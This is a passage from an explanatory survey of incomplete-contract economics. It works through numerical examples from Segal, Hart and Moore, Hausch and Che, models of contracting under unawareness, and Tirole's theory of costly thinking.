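These improvements are limited. Between any two states, a good's leverage can differ by at most A, the gap between the highest and lowest leverage, which is 200 here. If the contract's terms differed by more than that, the party with the worse terms in the true state would do better by claiming the other state, whatever the contract ordered when the parties disagreed. The contract can therefore have at most eight steps of 25. With eight goods, the number of gold-plated ones can be anything from zero to seven, so eight steps are just enough. With more than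 eight goods, the contract can't fully reward research in some mixes.

Suppose each wrong good is equally likely to be gold-plated or a cheap imitation, independently of the others. The best contract then covers the eight most likely numbers of gold-plated goods, those around half of the wrong goods. As n grows, the actual number varies more widely, so the eight steps are less likely to cover it.

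| Number of goods | Chance that the contract covers the actual mix | What the contract adds to the seller's return | Her total return from research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 25 | 50 |
| 11 | 98.8% | 24.71 | 49.71 |
| 101 | 57.4% | 14.35 | 39.35 |
| 1,001 | 20.0% | 4.99 | 29.99 |
| 10,001 | 6.4% | 1.59 | 26.59 |

The research costs 30, so the seller stops investing once there are about a thousand goods. Beyond that point, total welfare under the best contract is 80, the same as under the null contract.

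The same reasoning puts a ceiling on what any contract can add. It cannot exceed A times the chance of the single likeliest number of gold-plated goods. Segal's Theorem 1 appears to set a very slightly looser ceiling:

A / 2ⁿ⁻¹ × [1 + C(n−1, ⌊(n−1)/2⌋)]

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and the half-brackets mean rounding down. Without the added 1, the expression is the ceiling just derived. The full expression equals 0.75A for 3 goods, 0.25A for 11 and 0.08A for 101. It is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of goods, so quadrupling the number of goods roughly halves it.

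The ceiling falls slowly as the number of goods grows. In the example, it is 150 for 3 goods and about 49 for 11, but no contract could add more than 25 anyway, so the theorem does not restrict the parties until there are several dozen goods. Larger mistakes also keep the contract useful with more goods. If the gold-plated good were even more expensive, A would be larger and the contract could include more steps. Segal proves a result about a limit, so anyone applying it to a real purchase has to argue that the number of relevant goods is large compared with the stakes of ordering the wrong one.

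### When the parties can describe only a few goods afterwards

Segal's result requires more than a large number of goods. If every wrong good were gold-plated, a contract could let the seller choose the good at a fixed price. Even with a million goods, she would always choose the regular one and have the full incentive to invest.

A less obvious contract works if the parties know in advance how many goods of each kind there will be. Suppose there are 101 goods, and that exactly 50 will be gold-plated and 50 will be cheap imitations, though nobody knows which. The buyer draws up a shortlist of 51 goods, and the seller picks one from it at a fixed price. He would like to list only gold-plated goods, but there are only 50, so he adds the regular good. She picks the regular good because it gives him the least leverage over her. This contract also gives her the full 50 from research, and it works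 just as well with 10,001 goods. The parties' difficulty in the previous example came from not knowing how many goods of each kind there would be.

The shortlist is not very practical, though, because the buyer must describe 51 goods, or 5,001 in the larger case, when only one is worth making. Segal's second main result is that contracts achieve nothing in a much broader class of environments when trades are costly to describe both before and after the state is known.

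Suppose the parties have time to describe only ten of the 101 goods before production must begin. A buyer who chooses the ten can list only gold-plated goods, and a seller who chooses them can list only cheap imitations. As long as there are at least ten of each, neither party has to list the regular good, so its cost has no effect on the outcome. The contract then adds nothing to the seller's incentive, and knowing the mix of goods no longer helps.

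The limit on descriptions makes contracts useless only in combination with renegotiation. Parties who could commit not to renegotiate would need to describe just one good, the one the seller offers at a stated price. Even without that commitment, the two-good contract would work for any number of goods if the wrong goods were either all gold-plated or all cheap imitations, because one party would still name only the regular good.

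### Hart and Moore's widgets

Hart and Moore's model needs no gold plating. It has N widgets, one of which, the *special* widget, will be the one to trade. This widget is worth v to the buyer and costs the seller either c₁ or c₂, where c₁ < c₂ < v. If she invests σ, her cost is c₁ with probability π(σ), which rises with σ at a diminishing rate. The efficient investment maximises π(σ)(c₂ − c₁) − σ. The other N − 1 widgets are *generic*, and their costs are spaced evenly between c₁ and c₂.

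Take c₁ = 20, c₂ = 70 and N = 10, so the generic widgets cost 25, 30 and so on up to 65. Suppose also that the buyer has all the bargaining power if they renegotiate. With no contract, he would take every gain from a lower cost, so the seller would invest nothing.

*Foundations of Incomplete Contracts*, a set of slides by McDowall, Palazzo and colleagues on Hart and Moore's paper, works through a contract that requires the seller to supply one widget, of her own choice, at a fixed price. If the special widget costs 20, it is the cheapest and she supplies it. If it costs 70, she proposes to supply the generic widget that costs 25. The buyer then offers her 45 extra to supply the special one, which just covers the additional cost and leaves her as well off as if she had spent 25. A successful investment therefore saves her only 5, although it lowers the cost of producing the special widget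 by 50.

Letting the buyer choose does not help. If the special widget costs 20, he demands the generic widget that costs 65, then accepts the special one in return for a price cut of 45. If the special widget costs 70, he demands it. The seller's payoff again differs by only 5 between the two cases.

If the investment succeeds, the ten widgets cost 20, 25, 30 and so on up to 65. If it fails, they cost 25, 30, 35 and so on up to 70. The general reason is that these lists differ by only 5 at each rank, from the cheapest widget to the most expensive. After renegotiation, the seller's payoff depends only on payments and on the cost of the widget the contract assigned. Since nobody knew in advance which name would go with which cost, a message game cannot make success worth more than 5 to her on average. For any N, the most she can gain from success is (c₂ − c₁)/N.

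| Number of widgets | Seller's gain from a successful investment |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50 |
| 2 | 25 |
| 10 | 5 |
| 50 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 |

Hart and Moore prove that as the number of widgets, N, tends to infinity, the amount the investing party invests tends to zero whatever the contract, so the parties may as well have no contract. The gain from a contract falls much faster than in Segal's model, because the incentive to invest always falls to a tenth when the number of widgets rises tenfold.

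The speed comes from the rather special assumption that the generic costs exactly fill the range over which the special widget's cost can move, so the saving disappears among them. If every generic widget cost more than 70, the special one would always be the cheapest, and a seller who could choose her own widget would keep the full 50. Hart and Moore show that a rigorous model can produce a nearly worthless contract, which their critics had doubted, but they don't show how often real costs line up in this way.

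The result also depends on how the parties bargain. Lyon and Rasmusen (2001), in *Option Contracts and Renegotiation in Complex Environments*, restore the efficient outcome by ruling out threats that would hurt both sides. Evans (2002), in *Simple Efficient Contracts in Complex Environments*, generally restores it by modelling renegotiation as bargaining with no final round.

Grossman, Hart and Moore needed a reason why parties would leave the return on their investments to later bargaining for their theory of ownership to hold, and parties would do so if a contract were worthless.

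### Investments that help the other side

In both models, the investor lowers her own costs. Hausch and Che (1999), in *Cooperative Investments and the Value of Contracting*, call such investments *selfish* and note that earlier work had found contracts that make parties invest efficiently in them. They obtain very different results for *cooperative* investments, which directly benefit the other party. The seller's research in the original hold-up example was cooperative because it raised the good's value to the buyer from 100 to 150.

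In that example, contracts fail even with only one good. Suppose the contract requires the seller to deliver the good for 60 and the court cannot judge its quality. She gets 60 less her production cost of 20 whether or not she has done the research, so the research brings her nothing. Under the null contract it brought her 25, so promising to trade has made the hold-up problem worse.

A message game cannot fix this. The research raises the good's leverage from 60 to 85, so any order to trade improves the buyer's bargaining position more if the seller has invested than if she has not. He can always act as if the good were worth 100 and do at least as well from the contract as if that were true. The contract therefore cannot raise the 25 she gets from an equal split, and it may lower it. The best the parties can do is leave it at 25, which the null contract does.

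Vercammen, in *Cooperative Investment and the Value of Contracting with Transaction Costs*, describes this as a strong result that holds when the investment is purely cooperative and the parties cannot commit not to renegotiate. He also finds that contracts generally become valuable again under a different assumption about what the buyer and seller know. An earlier version, *Cooperative Investments and the Value of Contracting* (1997), reports that parties who can commit not to renegotiate can reach the efficient outcome in a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

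This seems a more serious problem for contracts in practice than a thousand indistinguishable widgets, because much of what firms want from a supplier is cooperative in this sense. They want the supplier to learn about their needs and improve the product accordingly. The result also holds exactly, not just in the limit. Its weak point is the assumption that the investment is purely cooperative, since a supplier who improves a product may well learn to make it more cheaply at the same time.

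### Whether the missing description matters after all

None of the results so far depends on goods being impossible to describe in advance. Hart and Moore prove their theorem for parties who can describe every widget when they sign but don't know which one they will need. Segal likewise lets the contract use any messages, and finds that the outcome approaches that of a model in which the parties can contract on trade only after the state is known. In Hausch and Che's setting, there may be only one good to describe.

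So a defender of the irrelevance theorem can accept all three models. The theorem compares parties who can describe the future with parties who cannot, and in these models both groups do equally badly. Maskin and Tirole cite them among the few papers that study "very structured environments" and show that the best complete contract is no contract at all.

Segal, and Hart and Moore, show that the null contract is approximately optimal when the number of goods is very large and the parties are risk-neutral and cannot commit not to renegotiate. With few goods, a contract can do much better. Risk aversion also changes the result, because a lottery can punish a risk-averse party without rewarding the other party. Hart and Moore agree that the problem is solved if the parties can commit not to renegotiate, because the contract can then give the seller the sole right to make an offer, even if nobody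 could have described the widget beforehand.

Hart and Moore have one example aimed at the irrelevance theorem itself. They keep the same widgets and still allow renegotiation, but suppose the parties know from the start which widget will be special and what the generic ones will cost. Only the cost of the special widget is uncertain. If the parties can describe that widget, they agree to trade it at a fixed price. The seller keeps all of any cost saving and so invests efficiently. There is nothing to renegotiate because the contract already specifies the right widget.

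If the parties cannot describe it, the contract can refer only to widgets in general, and they again face the two nearly identical lists of costs. The difference is stark with the figures used above, which were 100 widgets and research that costs 30 and is sure to succeed.

| | Widget describable | Widget indescribable |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's return from research | 50 | At most 0.50 |
| Does she invest? | Yes | No |
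| Total welfare | 100 | 80 |

Maskin and Tirole's theorem for parties who cannot commit not to renegotiate rules this example out by requiring a version of welfare-neutrality that takes renegotiation into account. The example shows how demanding that condition is. If the parties could commit, the buyer's willingness to pay 150 for only one of the widgets would identify it. With renegotiation, he expects to end up with that widget whatever the contract requires, so his valuation no longer reveals which one it is. That leaves only the seller's costs as a source of information, and they look almost the same whether or not she has invested. The fixed-price contract still gives her 50 more in one case than in the other, and no game without descriptions can come close to reproducing that difference.

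This is a better counterexample than the coloured widgets, because the parties lack a description of the good itself rather than of a revealing detail that nobody cares about. But it requires an unusual kind of ignorance, in which the parties already know which widget they want and yet cannot identify it to a court. If they had a drawing or a sample, they could simply attach it to the contract. The example fits best when the parties share an understanding of what they want but cannot yet draw it or put it into words, as with Tirole's lecture, though they would have to know what they want more precisely than he says he did.

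## The case that parties are unaware of what could happen

Segal, and Hart and Moore, keep the assumption that the parties foresee every value and cost that might arise. Other economists have built models without it, in which at least one party has never thought of some possible events and so cannot forecast what they would be worth.

*Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) takes an example from Hart's experience. When Hart was planning to build a house, it did not occur to him that city regulations might forbid putting the driveway where he wanted it.

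### Unaware and uncertain

People are *unaware* of a possibility if they do not have it in mind. Someone who gives an event a one-in-a-million chance is aware of it and can work out what insurance against it is worth. Zhao (2010), in *Unawareness and Contracts*, says that people who are uncertain about something know that they don't know it, while people who are unaware of it don't know that they don't know it, don't know that they don't know that, and so on without end.

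People who are unaware of an event can behave differently from people who think it has no chance of happening. Filiz-Ozbay (2011), in *Incorporating Unawareness into Contract Theory*, imagines a good that could suffer either low or high damage. A buyer accepts a policy that covers only low damage, at a price equal to that damage, but would pay more for a policy that covers both. A buyer who was sure that high damage could not happen would pay nothing extra to cover it, but one who had never thought of it might, because reading the policy would bring it to mind.

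### Why one list of states is not enough

Economists usually model knowledge with a single list of states. For each state, the model specifies which states the person then considers possible. An event is the set of states in which it happens. Dekel and colleagues prove that unawareness does not fit into such a model if it has three properties:

- Someone who is unaware of an event does not know that it has happened, and does not know that they don't know.
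- Nobody knows that they are unaware of a particular event (though they may suspect that they are missing something).
- Someone who is unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it.

Standard models also assume that people know anything that is true in every state. Suppose a homeowner is unaware of the driveway rule. The third property implies that she is also unaware of her unawareness, and the first then implies that she doesn't know that she doesn't know she is unaware of the rule. But the second implies that it is true in every state that she doesn't know she is unaware of the rule, so she must know that she doesn't know this. This is a contradiction, so in these models she cannot be unaware of the rule, or of anything else.

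In symbols, let K(E) be the states in which she knows E, U(E) the states in which she is unaware of E, Ω the set of all states and ¬ "not". Then

U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅

Dropping the assumption that people know whatever is true in every state does not help if they still know everything that follows from what they know. Anyone unaware of one thing would then know nothing at all.

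An example adapted from Sherlock Holmes shows the problem. A dog would bark at a human intruder, and a cat would howl at an intruding dog. One night both are quiet, and Holmes concludes that nobody came. Watson draws no conclusion and still considers all three states possible (a man, a dog or nobody), so he seems to be unaware of a human intruder. In the model, two statements are the same event if they are true in the same states. Watson is unaware of a human intruder only in the state where nobody came, so "Watson is unaware of a human intruder" and "nobody came" are the same event. Since Watson has thought of the possibility that nobody came, the model implies that he has also thought of being unaware of a human intruder, and so has thought of a human intruder after all.

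Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to using the same states for both the economist's description of what could happen and the person's own. If the person is unaware of something, their description ought to be less complete than the economist's.

*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) therefore replaces the single list with several state spaces, some more detailed than others. Zhao illustrates the idea with a worker who is considering a job. The full space has four states, because pay may be high or low and working conditions may be good or bad. If the worker has thought only about pay, his own space has two states, "high pay" and "low pay". Both "high pay, good conditions" and "high pay, bad conditions" correspond to his "high pay". Removing states from a single list would only rule out some combinations of pay and conditions, whereas this worker has not considered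 conditions at all.

The spaces are only partly ordered by richness, since a space that describes only pay is neither richer nor poorer than one that describes only working conditions. The model also covers several people at once, so an employer can know what the worker has overlooked while the worker has no idea that there is anything to overlook.

### An insurer who chooses what to mention

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies*, noted that hurdles remained before economists could apply such models to contracts. Filiz-Ozbay's model is one of the first applied to contracts. In it, an insurer knows every way a good could be damaged, while the buyer has thought of only some. The insurer decides which kinds of damage to mention in the contract, and the buyer then takes those into account.

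A clause in an insurance contract can alert the buyer to a danger even if it excludes that danger from cover. Filiz-Ozbay therefore calls a contract complete if it excludes tsunamis by name, but incomplete if it omits them and the buyer has never thought of them. A general clause that excludes everything not listed does not alert the buyer, because she believes the contract already lists every danger.

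In one of Filiz-Ozbay's examples, the good is worth 1,000 and will suffer damage of either 100 (with 99% probability) or 900 (with 1% probability). The buyer has thought only of the damage of 100, so she considers it certain. Her utility is the square root of her remaining wealth.

If the insurer leaves out the larger loss, he can charge at most 100 to cover the smaller one. He pays out 99 on average and makes a profit of 1. The buyer thinks she breaks even, but she would be better off uninsured. If the larger loss occurs, she has paid the premium, gets nothing back and is left with no wealth. Her true expected utility is 29.7 with the policy and 29.8 without it.

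If he mentions the larger loss, she has to decide how likely it is. He could state a probability, but she would have no reason to believe it. If she settles on a probability of p, the highest premium k that she will pay for full cover satisfies

√(1000 − k) = 30(1 − p) + 10p

so k = 100 + 1200p − 400p². The insurer's profit depends heavily on what she comes to believe:

| What the contract covers | Probability the buyer gives the larger loss | Highest premium | Average payout | Insurer's profit |
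|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller loss only, larger not mentioned | Not considered | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| Both losses | 0.5% | 105.99 | 108 | −2.01 |
| Both losses | 1% (correct) | 111.96 | 108 | 3.96 |
| Both losses | 75% | 775 | 108 | 667 |
| Both losses | 99% | 895.96 | 108 | 787.96 |

Filiz-Ozbay at first lets the buyer hold any belief under which she expects the insurer to at least break even. This permits very different equilibria. If the clause would make her think the larger loss very unlikely, the insurer leaves it out. If it would make her think the larger loss almost certain, he can charge 896 for cover that costs him 108.

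The belief of 99% looks odd once she asks why he raised the subject, since by her figures he makes only 3.96 from full cover and could have made 99 by keeping quiet. Filiz-Ozbay therefore also looks at *consistent* equilibria, in which the contract must be the insurer's best choice given the buyer's beliefs. With full cover, she can then give the larger loss a probability of at most 75%, and the premium can be at most 775. So even a buyer who thinks carefully about the insurer's motives can pay about seven times what the cover costs him.

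There is also always a consistent equilibrium in which the insurer tells her nothing new. If the hidden loss were smaller than the one she expected, he would never want to mention it, because doing so would only lower what she would pay.

Competition gives insurers a reason to mention a loss that the buyer is unaware of. Suppose that every insurer covers only the smaller loss and charges 99, which is what the cover costs on average. One of them could offer to cover both losses. The buyer would realize that the others would lose money if the smaller loss were more than 99% likely, so she would give the larger loss a probability of at least 1%. The insurer who mentioned it could then charge nearly 112 for cover that costs 108. This example therefore has no symmetric equilibrium in which all the insurers stay silent, but it does have one in which they all offer full cover at 108. Filiz-Ozbay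 recommends competition partly because it is hard to prove in court that an insurer left something out on purpose.

### An employer who needs evidence of effort

In *Asymmetric Awareness and Moral Hazard* (Auster 2012), the party who knows more also has to motivate the other. A firm's owner wants to hire a manager. She knows that one of the firm's products might harm consumers and force a recall, but he has never thought of this. If she says nothing, she can arrange to pay him the minimum after a recall, and he will take the job on worse terms than he realises. If she tells him, she can use a recall as evidence that he did not work hard.

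The coloured-widget example can illustrate her choice. Suppose the manager is like the worker in that example. His utility is the square root of his pay, minus 3 if he works hard, and he could get a utility of 7 elsewhere. Paying him by results alone then costs the owner 116 on average.

Suppose first that a recall never happens if he works hard but has a 50% chance of happening if he shirks. The owner can tell him about recalls and offer him 100 if there is no recall and nothing if there is one. Hard work then gives him 10 − 3 = 7 and shirking gives him 5, so he works hard, and she saves 16. But if a recall has a 20% chance whatever he does, it gives no information about his effort. By not telling him about recalls, she avoids paying him a fifth of the time and saves 23.2 on average.

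Auster's general result is that the owner should disclose events that are very unlikely if the manager works hard but are strong evidence about whether he did. If she could observe his effort directly, she would disclose nothing. Under fairly mild conditions, the manager has no reason to be suspicious, because the contract is the one a profit-maximising owner would offer if the world were as he sees it.

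*Incentives for Unaware Agents* (von Thadden and Zhao, 2012) reverses the trade-off. Here the agent is unaware of some of her possible actions and follows a default instead. Zhao gives the example of an employee who has never thought of idling in the online world Second Life at the office. Telling the agent about her options makes the job more attractive to her, but the employer then has to give her a reason not to choose the ones that are bad for him. According to Auster's summary, the employer should leave her unaware if the default is close enough to the ideal level of effort. When agents differ, unawareness reinforces itself, since employers offer contracts that keep agents unaware when many of them already are.

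The less aware party may also be the one who writes the contract. *Rationalizable screening and disclosure under unawareness* studies a buyer who has not thought of some of the costs a supplier might have. Auster and Pavoni (2024), in *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness*, find conditions under which an agent gains by leaving the principal unaware of useful options, because the principal then loses more by interfering with the agent's choices.

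### Parties who disagree about what happened

Differences in awareness can also matter after the event. In *Differential awareness, ambiguity, and incomplete contracts* (Grant, Kline and Quiggin, 2012), the parties' descriptions of the world are coarser than the world itself, so they may disagree about which state has occurred and therefore about what the contract requires. *A matter of interpretation* (Grant, Kline and Quiggin, 2012) describes parties who share a language but not a common understanding of the world.

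For example, suppose a policy covers floods but not faulty drains, and a swollen river forces water up through the drains. If neither the buyer nor the insurer thought of this case when they signed, each may sincerely believe that the wording supports them. Grant and colleagues show that parties who face such disputes may prefer a simpler, less ambiguous contract, and so may leave out terms they could have written.

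### Which assumptions of the theorem fail

Maskin and Tirole assume that the parties agree at signing on the possible payoffs and their probabilities, and that both later learn the state. Each of these models drops part of that assumption.

| Model | What a party lacks | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Filiz-Ozbay | Some possible losses and, after hearing of them, their probabilities | Equal awareness at signing, then a common prior over payoffs |
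| Auster | Some events that affect the firm's results | Equal awareness at signing |
| von Thadden and Zhao | Some of her own possible actions | A shared list of actions and payoffs |
| Grant and colleagues | Distinctions needed to tell states apart | A shared understanding of which state has occurred |

In the insurance example, the contract could include the loss the buyer is unaware of without describing it, by covering "any damage". But she would pay no more for this than for cover against a loss of 100, because she thinks the two are the same, and the insurer knows that the wider cover would cost him 9 more on average. Writing the contract in terms of payoffs would not help either. If it included a case in which she loses 900, she would learn of that loss even if no cause were named, so an insurer who preferred to keep her unaware would not propose it.

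Unawareness that lasts until the parties trade also weakens the message game. In Maskin and Tirole's general version, one party lists the feasible actions, and the other can object by producing an action that the list omits. A party who has never thought of the omitted action cannot object, and Auster and Pavoni show why the other party might want to leave it out.

This is a stronger reply to the theorem than Hart and Moore's widgets, because it does not depend on a large number of goods or on renegotiation. However, it gives less support to the theory of ownership that the theorem threatened. The owner of Hart's power plant avoids building next to the mine because he expects the mine to overcharge him. An owner unaware of any such danger would build there, so fear of hold-up would not make him underinvest. Most of the models also concern one party who knows more than the other. If both parties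 have overlooked the same event, the question is whether they can still forecast their payoffs without foreseeing it.

### Mechanisms that pool awareness

A defender of the theorem can answer that the parties could use a mechanism to share what they have thought of. *Mechanism Design under Unawareness* (Pram and Schipper, 2025) develops this idea. A designer who is unaware of some possibilities cannot commit to a rule that covers all of them, but she can commit to choosing whatever has the greatest total value once the participants have pooled their awareness.

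In *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness*, participants communicate back and forth, reporting their values and making one another aware of new possibilities. The payments build on the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, in which each participant pays for any loss that their reported preferences impose on the others. Each participant therefore does best by reporting their values truthfully.

An illustrative version of the coal example shows why truthful values are not enough. The plant and the mine must choose a site together, but only the mine's owner has thought about ash.

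| Site | Plant's value before considering ash | Plant's value after considering ash | Mine's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next to the mine | 100 | 40 | 30 |
| Between several mines | 80 | 80 | 20 |

If the mine's owner says nothing, the site next to the mine appears to have the higher total value, 130 against 100, and he gets 30. If he mentions the ash, the totals become 70 and 100, the mechanism chooses the other site, and he gets 20. He owes no payment in either case, because the plant's owner, deciding alone, would have chosen the same site. He therefore needs a reward of more than 10 to speak up.

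The plant's owner can afford this. The better site gives him 80, and he pays 10 for moving the choice away from the site the mine's owner prefers, which leaves him 70. He would actually have got only 40 next to the mine. Any reward between 10 and 30 therefore leaves both owners better off than if the mine's owner had kept quiet.

People can also collect these rewards for raising possibilities that don't affect anyone's values. Others may then refuse to take part for fear of having to pay for useless information. Pram and Schipper (2025) discuss this problem in *Supplementary Appendix to “Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness”*.

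Pram and Schipper show that the designer can get an efficient decision even if she is unaware of some possibilities. This answers the objection that nobody can design a mechanism for possibilities they have not thought of, but only when at least one participant has thought of them. The result also assumes that each participant's payoff is the value they place on the outcome plus any money they receive, and that this value does not depend on what the others know. The insurance buyer meets neither condition, since she is risk-averse and cannot value the cover without knowing how likely the larger loss is, which only the insurer knows.

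Maskin and Tirole's contract also does more than commit the parties to efficiency. It fixes what each party gets under each pattern of payoffs, so that it can reward investments made beforehand, which an efficient choice of site does not do by itself.

The parties would also have to adopt the mechanism. An insurer who profits from the buyer's unawareness has no reason to propose it, and the buyer does not know that she needs it. The mechanism seems more promising when an outside body sets the rules, such as a government agency that runs procurement for a complex public project.

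## The case that thinking ahead and writing terms cost too much

In most models of unawareness, a party discovers what it has overlooked only when someone else mentions it. But a party who suspects that something is missing can look for it, or pay lawyers and engineers to look. Tirole (2009), in *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts*, bases a theory of contracts on the cost of this search. In his example, the parties could easily index their contract to the price of oil, but only if it occurs to them that the price might rise.

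Ten years earlier, Tirole and Maskin had argued that parties lose little by being unable to describe the future. Tirole does not withdraw that result in the later paper. The parties in it still know their possible gains and the probability of each, and still cannot describe the design they may need. But they can put effort into discovering that design before they sign. Tirole calls them "unaware, but aware that they are unaware".

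### How much a buyer thinks

In an illustrative example, a buyer and a seller both know a standard design that costs the seller 20 to produce. Half of the time, it is worth 150 to the buyer. The other half of the time, it has a flaw that lowers its value to 90, and a different design would be worth 150 at the same production cost.

Before signing, the buyer can look for the flaw. He chooses a probability b, at a cost of 10b², and if there is a flaw, he finds both it and the right design with that probability. The seller cannot see how hard he has looked. They split any gains equally, both at signing and later. Suppose for now that the seller can correct a flawed design after delivery at no cost.

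If he finds the flaw, they sign for the right design at a price of 85, which splits the gains of 130. If he finds nothing, they sign for the standard design. He learns on delivery whether it is flawed. If it is, correcting it adds 60 in value, and he has to pay her 30 for the correction.

The price of the standard design is lower because the seller expects this later payment. Suppose she expects the buyer to find half of all flaws. Out of every four deals, one will then be for the right design, one will be for a standard design with an undetected flaw, and two will be for a standard design that suits him. One in three standard contracts is therefore flawed, and she expects to collect an average of 10 later per standard contract, so the price is 75 instead of 85.

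An undetected flaw costs the buyer 75 + 30 = 105 in total, so finding it saves him 20. Since a flaw exists only half of the time, raising b by one percentage point is worth 0.10 to him. At b = 50%, one more point also costs about 0.10, so he looks exactly as hard as she expected. No other expectation would be correct:

| Chance of finding a flaw that the seller expects | Price of the standard design | Buyer's saving from finding a flaw | Chance the buyer would actually choose |
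|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70 | 15 | 37.5% |
| 50% | 75 | 20 | 50% |
| 100% | 85 | 30 | 75% |

The harder she expects him to look, the smaller the discount she gives on the standard design, and the more he gains by looking. In general, the buyer looks until

T′(b) = ρa + ρ(h − ρ̂σΔ)

where T′(b) is the marginal cost of looking, ρ is the probability of a flaw, a is the cost of correcting it later, and h is what the seller extracts on top of that cost. The last term is the discount on the standard design. It multiplies ρ̂, the probability of a flaw when he has found nothing, by the seller's bargaining share σ and the loss of value Δ. Here the right-hand side is ½ × (30 − 10) = 10.

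### Thinking as a contest over surplus

The buyer's search costs 2.5 and brings no joint benefit, because the seller could have corrected any flaw for free, so total welfare falls from 130 to 127.5. Tirole calls the resulting contract too complete. The search only moves 20 from the seller to the buyer whenever he finds a flaw. He doesn't gain on average, because the price already allows for how hard he looks. He ends up with 62.5 and she gets 65. He would also get 65 if he could convince her that he would not look, but at the price she would then offer, he would look after all.

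A contract can also be too incomplete. Suppose correcting the design after delivery costs 56, and looking for flaws is harder and costs 24b². The buyer again finds half of all flaws.

| | Correction is free | Correction costs 56 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the right design | 85 | 85 |
| Price of the standard design | 75 | 75 |
| Buyer's later payment if it is flawed | 30 | 58 |
| Buyer's gain from finding the flaw first | 20 | 48 |
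| Seller's gain if he finds it first | −20 | 8 |
| Joint gain | 0 | 56 |
| Chance he finds it | 50% | 50% |
| Efficient chance | 0% | 58% |

When correction is expensive, the seller receives only part of the benefit of his search, so he searches too little. With these prices, this happens when correction costs more than 40. Below that, he searches too much.

The buyer would search less selfishly if he could sell what he found, but Tirole assumes that describing the right design also reveals that the standard one is wrong. Once the buyer has described it, the seller has no reason to pay for it. Kenneth Arrow made the same point about trade secrets, which an inventor cannot show to a potential customer without giving them away.

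The seller would not help the buyer search, because with free correction she would make 105 by keeping quiet about a flaw and 85 by mentioning it. Tirole therefore expects each party to specialise in looking for news that would be bad for it. Competition between sellers doesn't reduce the waste either, because finding a flaw would still save the buyer 20. It would push the price of the right design down to 20 and that of the standard design to 10, which is below cost, because the winner expects to make up the difference on corrections.

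This also changes the theory of ownership. Grossman and Hart took gaps in contracts as given and explained ownership as a response to them. In Tirole's model, a buyer who owns the seller's technology can correct the design himself, so he has less reason to search and signs a less complete contract. Trusting the supplier has the same effect. So if firms that own their suppliers have vaguer contracts, the ownership may have caused the vagueness. Tirole interprets Jonathan Levin and Steven Tadelis's finding that local governments tend to provide complex services in-house in this way. As an example of how much contracting can cost, he notes that negotiating the London Underground's public-private partnership cost £180 million, not counting the bidders' own costs.

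### Whether a message game would save the thinking

When correction is free, a contract entitling the buyer to corrections at no charge would remove his reason to search. Tirole accepts that parties can write contracts that later reveal a design they could not describe in advance, and that these contracts could change who gains from a correction. He rules out some of these contracts by assuming that the buyer takes delivery before he learns whether the design suits him, so no procedure can test his willingness to pay beforehand, and that no third party can collect fines.

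His other argument is that the seller should usually earn something from corrections. Suppose she can also invest in an improvement that raises the buyer's value by 60 once she adjusts the design to use it. If she earned nothing from adjustments, she would not invest. But an adjustment that uses her investment and one that repairs a flaw may look the same in terms of both parties' preferences, and then no message game can make the buyer pay her for one and not the other. The welfare-neutrality condition in Maskin and Tirole's own theorem excludes such cases, which seriously limits the theorem here.

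When correction is expensive, a simpler obstacle is that the buyer searches before there is a contract, so the contract cannot reward him for searching. Maskin and Tirole's analysis begins at signing, so it omits this stage. The search may also leave one party better informed at signing, and Kunimoto found that indescribability can matter in that case.

Tirole notes a further gap in the 1999 argument, which assumes that parties can describe actions at no cost once the state is known. Segal's limit on how many goods the parties can describe is one way to drop this assumption. In the opening-round version of the message game, a fee of 1 let the seller ask for 91 instead of 90. If working through the full game would also cost the buyer 15 in time and advice, the seller could ask for 106. She could add the same 15 to her price without doing research, so her reward for research would still be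 50. A payment at signing could compensate the buyer for the higher price. The seller's incentive to do research would change only if an improved good were harder to think through than a plain one.

### Putting off the thinking

Sometimes the parties do better to postpone a decision. Suppose a joint venture loses 10 for each month it is idle, and the partners need a month to think through a decision that has a 20% chance of arising. Thinking it through before they start costs 10 for certain, while waiting until it arises costs 2 on average.

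Bolton and Faure-Grimaud's *Satisficing Contracts* (2010) applies this idea to two parties for whom deliberation takes time. It builds on their earlier *Thinking Ahead*, in which a single decision-maker who plans everything in advance starts later but then reacts faster. In the contract version, according to Tirole's summary of a 2007 draft, both parties know the available actions from the start but have to deliberate to learn what a risky one would bring them. They may agree on which action is better and still disagree about how long to think before choosing.

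Bolton and Faure-Grimaud find that the parties may leave some future transactions out of the contract, even though a court could enforce terms about them, and instead name who will decide them. A cautious partner with this right can sign now and think later, so she is less inclined to drag out the negotiations. The impatient partner may therefore choose to give her control. If a month's delay would cost him 10, and her later decision has a 20% chance of costing him 15, giving her control saves him 10 at an expected cost of 3.

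This gives control rights a purpose that does not depend on indescribable events. A message game would not save time, because the parties cannot report what an action is worth to them until somebody has worked it out. The model also rules out monetary compensation, so the impatient partner cannot pay the other to hurry. If he could, he might not need to give up control.

Ergin and Sarver (2010), in *A Unique Costly Contemplation Representation*, describe the preference for thinking later in general terms. Suppose that a coin toss will send someone to a seafood restaurant or a steak restaurant, and that thinking about one menu costs her 3 but gets her a dish worth 5 more than an arbitrary pick. If she sees the coin first, she thinks about one menu and gains 2. If she has to order from both menus before the toss, thinking about either one has only half a chance of mattering. It is worth 2.5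 and costs 3, so she doesn't bother. Ergin and Sarver show that preferences with this pattern, along with some more standard properties, fit the formula

V(A) = max over G of { E[ max over p in A of E(U | G) · p ] − c(G) }

where V(A) is the value of having menu A, G is a way of thinking about it, c(G) is the cost of that thinking, and E(U | G) · p is how much she then expects to like option p. In a reduced form of the model, her choices between menus pin down the costs uniquely. Maskin had set aside the cost of specifying contingencies because economists had no accepted way to measure it, and this result suggests that the cost of thinking, at least, is measurable in principle.

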